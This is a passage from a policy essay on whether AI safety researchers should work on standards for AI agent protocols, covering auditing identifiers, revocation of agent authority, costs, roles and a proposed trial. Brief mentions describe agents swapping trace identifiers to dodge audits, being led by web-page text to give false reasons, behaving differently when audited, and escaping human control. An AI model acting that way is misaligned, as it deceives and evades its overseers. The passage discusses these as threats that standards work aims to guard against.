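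Standards work and regulation are partly complementary for a provision like that. A specification makes cancellation possible, a law could force reluctant companies to support it, and each may be worth little without the other. California's employment law could similarly encourage companies to keep audit records, because an employer who must have a person corroborate a dismissal will want evidence that somebody did so. The records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose could help provide that evidence.

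A regulator may reject an existing standard. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some international standards directly for the AI Act, but that others were considered inadequate. A researcher who hopes a specification will become law should find out what regulators would need from it.

### Technical alignment

A protocol limits what a misbehaving agent can do to others, whereas alignment research is meant to stop the agent from misbehaving. If the research succeeds, it helps wherever the model runs, even when an agent bypasses every protocol. Protocols barely reduce most of the worst risks, so someone who worries mainly about catastrophe has a strong reason to prefer alignment research.

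Peter Cihon, who had urged experts to join standards bodies in 2019, accepted part of this argument. Replying to the 2022 EA Forum post as pcihon, he wrote that it is difficult for standards to "influence the vanguard". They mostly spread good practice from the leading developers to everyone else. He thought this raised obvious but not insurmountable problems for using standards in alignment. The leading developers will probably be the first to build dangerous models, and they have the least to learn from standards that describe what they already do.

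Roberts and Ziosi reached a similar conclusion from their interviews, which focused on bias in language models. They recommend that formal bodies such as ISO work on well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones, such as new ways to test models, to faster institutions. Their argument applies less to agent protocols, because the leading developers are already helping to write them and need them for their own products. It applies fully to any attempt to standardise alignment. A committee could require an agent to pursue its user's real goals, but it could not specify how to achieve this, because no method exists.

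Another commenter on the 2022 post, more sceptical than Cihon, suspected that a developer who wanted to build transformative AI safely would have to go beyond any standard, making standards a distraction. The commenter thought standards might also slow the most responsible developers and let one who ignored them win the race. In reply, someone who worked on standards pointed to their success on the web and argued that they would at least improve AI security. Another participant did not expect standards to solve alignment, but hoped they could limit how quickly an agent escapes human control, for example by regulating its internet access. The sceptical side granted that standards can help with security but still expected them to distract from alignment.

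In a separate discussion of safety standards, someone objected that nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful system is safe. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher who was then a member of JTC 21, replied that a committee can always decline to agree, which leaves such a system no way to comply with the standard. Where the law requires compliance, the company cannot sell the system in the EU or let it interact online with people there. Holtman expected the most unpredictable systems to be the easiest cases, because experts would soon agree that no available test could show they were safe. He added that the AI Act gives companies other legal options, though none that avoids all expert scrutiny.

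If Holtman is right, a standard can block an unsafe system even though nobody has solved alignment. This is a good answer to the sceptic in principle, but the EU later postponed the legal requirements for high-risk systems when the standards were late. That is not a direct test of Holtman's argument, because a late standard is different from a deliberate refusal to define a way to comply. Still, it suggests that legislators may change the law before they let a gap in a standard keep popular products off the market.

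Alignment work also has weaknesses. Karnofsky thought the best outcome would be a cheap method that kept working on systems far more capable than people, but in 2023 he doubted it would arrive soon. Most individual projects will contribute little to such a method, and companies still have to adopt any method that works. Standards might then help spread it to developers who would otherwise ignore it, so the sceptic's objection is partly about when to work on standards.

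### Cost, feedback and reversibility

| Work | Main costs | How soon results appear | How easily others can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Time to learn the procedures, travel, often a grant | Comments within days, use after months or years | With difficulty, once many companies depend on it |
| AI company | Less independence; the company pays the salary | Often within weeks or months | Easily, if managers change their minds |
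| Regulation | Long periods of drafting and persuasion | Usually after years | Slowly, through another law or a court case |
| Alignment | Supervision, computing power, sometimes access to private models | Within days for some experiments, but much later for whether a method works on stronger models | Published findings stay available, but companies can stop using a method |

Learning the procedures can take more time than any other part of standards work. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer to formal standards-making needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with it. If a researcher spends 18 months learning and then a year on the revocation rule, with the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, the rule takes effect after 3.5 years and V falls from 0.12 to 0.075 units. Over two and a half years of work, that is 0.03 units a year, a quarter of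 the original figure. The training would also be useful for later provisions, and MCP's process may take less time to learn. But someone who already knows the procedures has a large advantage if the decisive years are close.

Standards work is also difficult to do alongside another job. Another interviewee contrasted well-paid company representatives who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Participants who attend irregularly can slow a committee by reopening nearly settled questions. A safety researcher who cannot commit enough time may do more good by sending a careful review to someone who attends regularly.

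Quick feedback lets people abandon a bad plan sooner. A company employee can watch what users do with a new default and change it the following month. A standards author can get useful objections within days, but may wait years to learn whether a provision prevents any harm.

Reversibility matters more when a person is less confident that a provision is good. A spending limit that annoys customers without protecting them is easy to remove from one product, whereas a badly designed identifier in a standard could expose people for decades. If a provision is clearly beneficial, persistence is an advantage. Safeguards won inside a company are less durable, since a new product manager could remove one that took a year to win. Laws are more durable but not permanent. The EU adopted amendments to the AI Act less than two years after publishing it.

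### What safety employers and funders lack

There is little direct evidence about which kinds of workers AI safety employers are most short of. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that universities have no shortage of students who want to do safety research. This suggests that a typical beginner who turned down a training place would be easy to replace.

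Application numbers don't show that alignment has enough people. A field can have thousands of applicants and still lack experienced researchers to supervise them, and the best applicants may be far better than the next ones. Alignment does have substantial funding. Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of the publication Transformer, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024.

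Money and experienced people both seem scarce in standards work. Several of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed wanted small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, but there are few examples of such grants. Safety groups have recruited from outside the usual research programmes. James Gealy, SaferAI's head of standardisation, who helped to write "AI Agents Under EU Law", came to AI risk management after fifteen years in the American and European space industries. This is only one case, but it shows that standards groups can recruit people who would probably never have become alignment researchers.

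Standards work may also have few applicants because there are few jobs. A person who trains for it may find that only a handful of safety organisations can pay for it. Large companies may offer standards jobs too, but their priorities may not include safety.

### Why a few people can be right to go

Standards work can be a good choice for a few safety researchers but a poor one for most others. In the earlier example with ten specialists, the first adds 0.24 units, while the other nine add an average of 0.04 each, less than the 0.1 they could each add elsewhere. So the field should assign one person, or perhaps two, to that provision. Even if thirty provisions were equally promising, assigning one person to each would take only about 2% of the roughly 1,400 people who work on AI safety.

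People also differ in what they would give up to work on standards. Suppose one researcher could produce 0.6 units a year in alignment or 0.3 in standards, and another could produce 0.1 in alignment or 0.2 in standards. The first is better at both jobs, but the field gains most when the first does alignment and the second does standards, which produces 0.8 units in total, compared with 0.4 the other way round. Choosing standards workers only by who would be best at the job would therefore be a mistake.

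Cihon recommended a similar division of labour in 2022. He warned against treating demands on researchers' time lightly, and suggested that AI companies appoint dedicated staff to follow the standards bodies, who could invite an expert to a single meeting or circulate a draft for comments. He thought individuals could play the same role for the wider safety community, as Tony Barrett had done with NIST. For example, one person might follow the auditing draft full time, while an alignment researcher who knows how models conceal their reasoning might spend one afternoon on it.

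## Which skills and which moments make participation worthwhile

The person who follows the auditing draft full time needs different skills from the researcher who spends an afternoon on it. Timing matters for both, because a comment that could have changed a charter in May may be out of scope by December.

### What the work requires

The gap in the auditing draft, where an agent can swap its trace identifier, illustrates what a contributor has to know. To see that a signed token would close the gap, a contributor needs to know enough OAuth to understand who signs a token, which company it is meant for, and what happens to its contents when an agent exchanges it for a narrower one. To write the fix, they also need to understand workload identity, which is how a running program proves which service it is without anybody typing a password. Kühlewind and Birkholz note in their IETF draft that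 an agent may exist only for one small subtask while its records long outlast it, so the contributor also has to consider how to identify an agent that no longer exists. The draft's stronger forms of evidence rely on attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about the software it is running. The IETF has separate working groups for OAuth, workload identity, and attestation, and few people know all three well.

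Threat modelling for agents adds cases that an ordinary security review can miss. If a record includes the agent's reason for a purchase, for example, an identity engineer would ask whether a thief could forge that reason. A safety researcher would also ask whether text on a web page could have led the agent to give a false reason, or whether the agent would write something different if it expected an audit.

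Somebody then has to write the rule so that programmers can test it. They can't test "Agents should respond promptly to a cancellation". A better version is "a service that receives a cancellation must refuse every later request that carries the cancelled identifier", but it leaves out what a service should do if it was offline when the cancellation went out. If the hotel's and restaurant's programmers guess differently, the agent stays blocked at the hotel but can keep spending at the restaurant.

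Following consensus procedure mostly takes patience. Contributors answer the same objection again for people who missed the last meeting, and accept wording they like less than their own. They also have to find the right group. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than an outsider might expect, because groups with "AI" in their descriptions often work on different problems. In their slides for the July session on agent communication, the chairs directed questions about identity to one IETF group and questions about authorisation to another. Agentproto could coordinate with those groups but not direct them, so someone who sends a good proposal to the wrong list may only be referred to another group.

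There is little direct evidence about which skills each community lacks. Safety researchers probably lack the protocol and procedural skills, since so few of their papers deal with deployed systems. Standards engineers have those skills but less practice with agents that work against the people they act for. The division is not strict, though. Cullen Jennings of Cisco warned in July, as a safety researcher might, that some uses of agents may be impossible to secure reasonably today. Both communities seem short of people who will write the software.

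A job advertised by SaferAI shows what one safety employer looks for. According to the summary on the *Opportunities Board*, which the board labels as AI-generated, the job is full-time in Paris or London, with remote work for exceptional candidates. Besides drafting, the researcher would argue in committees for "precise, effective language", work out what a wording would mean in practice, and represent a perspective independent of industry. The summary does not mention programming, OAuth or cryptography. Leaving them out makes sense for standards on risk management, but someone hired for the skills listed would need an engineer's help with an agent protocol.

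### Training a researcher or hiring an engineer

A safety group can get the missing skills by training one of its researchers or by paying an experienced standards engineer and explaining what the group wants.

Suppose the researcher needs 18 months to learn the procedures, roughly what one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated, and the engineer costs twice as much per month but needs only one month of briefing. Over 30 months, the researcher does 12 months of useful work, and each useful month costs 2.5 months of the researcher's pay. The engineer does 29 months of useful work, and each costs about 2.1 months of the researcher's pay. The cost per useful month is equal at 35 months, and after that the researcher is cheaper. Training therefore suits someone who will probably stay in standards work for three years or more, but it is a poor choice for a group that expects the decisive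 years to end around 2030, since nearly half of the remaining time would go on training.

This comparison is a little unfair to the researcher, who can review drafts while learning. But it also leaves out the alignment research the researcher gives up, and the engineer's contacts, which seem to help a draft get adopted.

No briefing can prepare a hired engineer for every compromise. Suppose a working group offers to accept the revocation rule if services may ignore it for tasks already under way. The engineer might take the deal to keep the draft moving, especially if people in the group are possible future clients. A safety researcher would see that tasks already under way are the ones people most need to stop. Hiring can also make participation less open. The agenda for AUDIT's November session at the IETF included a request that speakers give their name and affiliation, and a contractor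 who named only a consultancy would leave the group unaware of who was paying.

For a first attempt, it makes sense for the engineer to write proposals and attend meetings while the researcher spends about a day a week on threats and checks each concession. The engineer could also link the formal and informal bodies. Krishnan expected the IETF to coordinate with open-source projects through people who take part in both. An engineer who already works in both can carry a proposal from one to the other, whereas a trainee would have to learn two sets of procedures.

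### Roles and the time they take

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Role | Time needed | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional reviewer | Half a day to two days per draft | A flaw or a missing case |
| Draft author | One or two days a week for two to four years | The questions a group discusses, and the wording |
| Implementer or test writer | A weekend for a demonstration, two to six months for software that others can rely on | Whether the provision works, and what counts as supporting it |
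| Government standards staff | A full-time job | The questions put to the public, and voluntary guidelines |
| Company maintainer | One day a week to full time, usually on an employer's payroll | Which proposals go ahead |
| Funder | A few days per grant, plus follow-up | Who can afford to take part |

Reviewing takes the least effort of any role, and a short email can have a visible effect. A day after Kühlewind announced the proposed auditing charter in May, Thomas Fossati replied that it overlapped with the work of several existing groups and suggested showing it to them, which the proposers did. In one of those groups, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which one company uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. In the Lisbon trip, that company could easily be a small restaurant with its own booking system. Sweeney needed experience with real systems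 to notice this problem, but probably not much time.

Authors need far more time. Martine Sophie Lenders, a doctoral student, has taken part in the IETF since 2015 and written several drafts, two of which became RFCs only recently. She was also doing other research, but most safety researchers would be too.

Writing implementations or tests is probably the best role for a newcomer who can program. An extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) needs at least one reference implementation in an official developer kit before maintainers will review it, according to MCP's guide to extensions. MCP's guidelines for proposals also require a test for any change to the core protocol that affects visible behaviour. The project ranks its developer kits in tiers, and when the Ruby kit reached version 1.0, MCP advertised its 100% pass rate on the tests. Developers who care about that score would notice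 a test that sends a cancelled token and checks for a refusal, although tests for an optional extension may not count towards the score. The IETF also holds a free weekend hackathon, open to anyone in person or online, where a programmer can try the work before committing to it.

Government staff decide what to ask the public and how to use the answers. NIST's agents programme is small enough that one person could make a difference, but it exists to promote adoption and American leadership as well as security, and a safety researcher who joined would have to work within those aims. Maintainers have the most direct power over a de facto standard. A newcomer cannot plan on becoming a maintainer, but can send maintainers work they want to merge.

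Funders can easily waste more money than anyone else involved, even though they spend the least time. For example, they might pay for a tenth reviewer when a draft has no programmer working on it. Before making a grant, a funder could ask the group's chairs or maintainers what is delaying the provision.

### What a newcomer can change at each stage

Before the IETF fixes a charter, one sentence can bring a whole subject into scope or keep it out, and proposing that sentence takes only an email. According to the IETF minutes, the area director welcomed edits to agentproto's charter at the July session, and a participant reported that David "from MCP" had already submitted one. Proposing a new group takes more work, because the organisers must request a session well before the meeting, as IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* explains. The main risk at this stage is that the group never forms.

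During drafting, a newcomer can change definitions, fields and requirements within the limits of the charter, but may spend months answering replies. Small changes to something developers already use are the easiest to win. For example, Parisa Foroughi pointed out in July that A2A already gives agents working towards the same objective a shared context identifier. Brian Trammell suggested that the new group could define what such an identifier means, in a form that A2A could adopt. A safety researcher could then ask for the definition to cover who may create the identifier and whether an agent may replace it, which might add two sentences to the text.

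Shortly before a specification's first stable version, a provision can still become mandatory without breaking much software. But by then developers want to ship, so a newcomer needs finished wording and working code. MCP's extensions leave more room for change than most specifications. Revisions of an experimental extension need not be compatible with each other, so even the format of an identifier can change. According to Model Context Protocol, an extension moves to beta once maintainers accept a proposal, and it needs a second proposal to become stable.

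A major revision reopens choices that seemed settled, because developers have to rewrite their software anyway. Newcomers still need to join early to influence what goes into it. The Model Context Protocol proposal to make each request self-contained dates from June 2025, thirteen months before the version that included it, and the proposal to remove sessions dates from March 2026. Someone who joined during the ten-week test of the final draft could have reported mistakes, but would have had little chance of adding a feature.

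After an incident, people who ignored a proposal may suddenly want it. This helps only if the group behind the proposal has its text and code ready, and if the proposal would have prevented the incident. Most of the work must therefore be done beforehand, possibly for an incident that never occurs. Rushing is also dangerous with identifiers because they are hard to change later.

### What is open in December 2026

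The IETF's auditing proposal is the best opening for a safety researcher. Its charter was still under discussion at the November session, whose agenda covered privacy and the difference between logging and auditing. Speakers were to present three use cases: an ordinary user, a company setting up cloud services, and recorded audio and text. The correction to the trace identifier would fit the proposed charter, which included changes to tokens. A newcomer can suggest a sentence for the charter if the IETF has not yet approved it, or put the same sentence in a comment on the architecture draft if it has.

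Agentproto is harder to judge. IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* listed no charter in July, though the IETF may have approved one since. A message that cancels a task could belong there, but the token that the message cancels belongs to the OAuth group for now. Kathleen Moriarty said in July that people had found OAuth a poor fit for agents and had proposed alternatives, so a year of work on OAuth tokens could lose some of its value if an alternative succeeds. Most safety researchers should follow agentproto without taking an active part.

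MCP is open to participants all year, though its maintainers only settled the stages an extension goes through in September. An extension for events, dated 5 October, is already marked final, so the process works. Anyone proposing an extension has to identify a responsible working group, according to Model Context Protocol, and maintainers review proposals during a set part of each release cycle. A company can still leave an extension out, which remains a weakness. But in Model Context Protocol's design each side declares its extensions, so an airline could refuse purchases from any agent that does not list the cancellation extension.

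The W3C's work on agent requirements is at the earliest stage of all. Le Hegaret's paper, a staff proposal meant for discussion at the W3C's annual conference in October, proposes pairing requirements for agents with requirements for users, along with actions for the W3C's security and privacy groups. The W3C may do little with it, but anyone can comment through a public mailing list or repository. Someone who takes an afternoon to ask that every agent let its user withdraw authority could affect what later groups start from.

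NIST's first two consultations on agents closed in March and April. In February, NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but gave no dates, and planned listening sessions from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries. It has since published a summary of the security replies. A safety group can collect evidence now about cancellations that fail between companies, and comment when a draft appears. It would make little sense to have someone wait for the draft full time.

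### A trial for two people

A funder could test whether this work is worthwhile by paying for a small trial from January 2027 to June 2028. An engineer who knows OAuth would work half time and a safety researcher one day a week, for a total of about one person-year. With the worked example's numbers, the pair would have to raise the chances of their provisions by about 4.4 percentage points in total to match the best alternative.

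They should choose two provisions at the start and resist adding more:

- In the IETF's auditing work, a service must take the trace identifier from the signed token whenever there is one.
- In an experimental MCP extension, one message cancels all the authority that came from a single approval, and each service reports whether it has complied.

The first is small and hard to add later. The second, the revocation rule, is more valuable but depends on many companies. Different people decide on each, so resistance from one working group cannot end the whole trial. The next IETF meetings would be convenient checkpoints. On the usual schedule, they should take place in Kuala Lumpur in March 2027, Berlin in July and Vancouver in November.

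| Checkpoint | What the pair should have by then | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | An answer from the auditing draft's authors, and an MCP working group willing to discuss cancellation | Somebody else is already writing the same text |
| July 2027 | Exact wording for both provisions, and a demonstration across four services | No sponsor at MCP, or no IETF group that accepts the identifier as its job |
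| November 2027 | Wording in a draft that a working group has adopted, or an extension ready for MCP's review | Neither of these, or no outside company committed to building either provision |
| June 2028 | Text that has survived a revision, and software running at two companies that do not employ the pair | No use outside the demonstration |

A reason to stop work on one provision need not end work on the other. If neither has any adopted text or an implementer by November, the pair should stop both rather than continue for the last seven months. A commitment should mean a named engineer and a planned release, because raising a hand at a meeting doesn't commit anyone to doing the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) workflow helps by letting maintainers close a proposal that has found no sponsor after six months.

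A refused request for an IETF session is a much weaker sign. IETF's *BOF Requests* lists refused requests on agent discovery from September 2025 and on collaboration between agents from January 2026, and both subjects had approved requests by June. AUDIT also got its session after a refusal. A decision moving to another body is more serious, for example if the auditing group leaves token contents to the OAuth group. The pair could follow the decision once, provided somebody in the new group wants the work. If it moves again, they should publish their text and leave.

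They should also stop if a reviewer shows that the identifier exposes users and nobody can fix the problem, or if engineers at large companies take over the provision and no longer need help. In the second case, the pair's time would add little, though they may be tempted to stay because things are going well.

After a year of meetings, the pair will find it hard to judge their own progress, so they should write down the stopping rules before they begin and ask someone outside the project to apply them. The engineer should also keep a public log of who first suggested each change, who else was asking for it, and how the group's text read before and after. The log would take a few minutes a week, and the next funder could use it even if both provisions failed.
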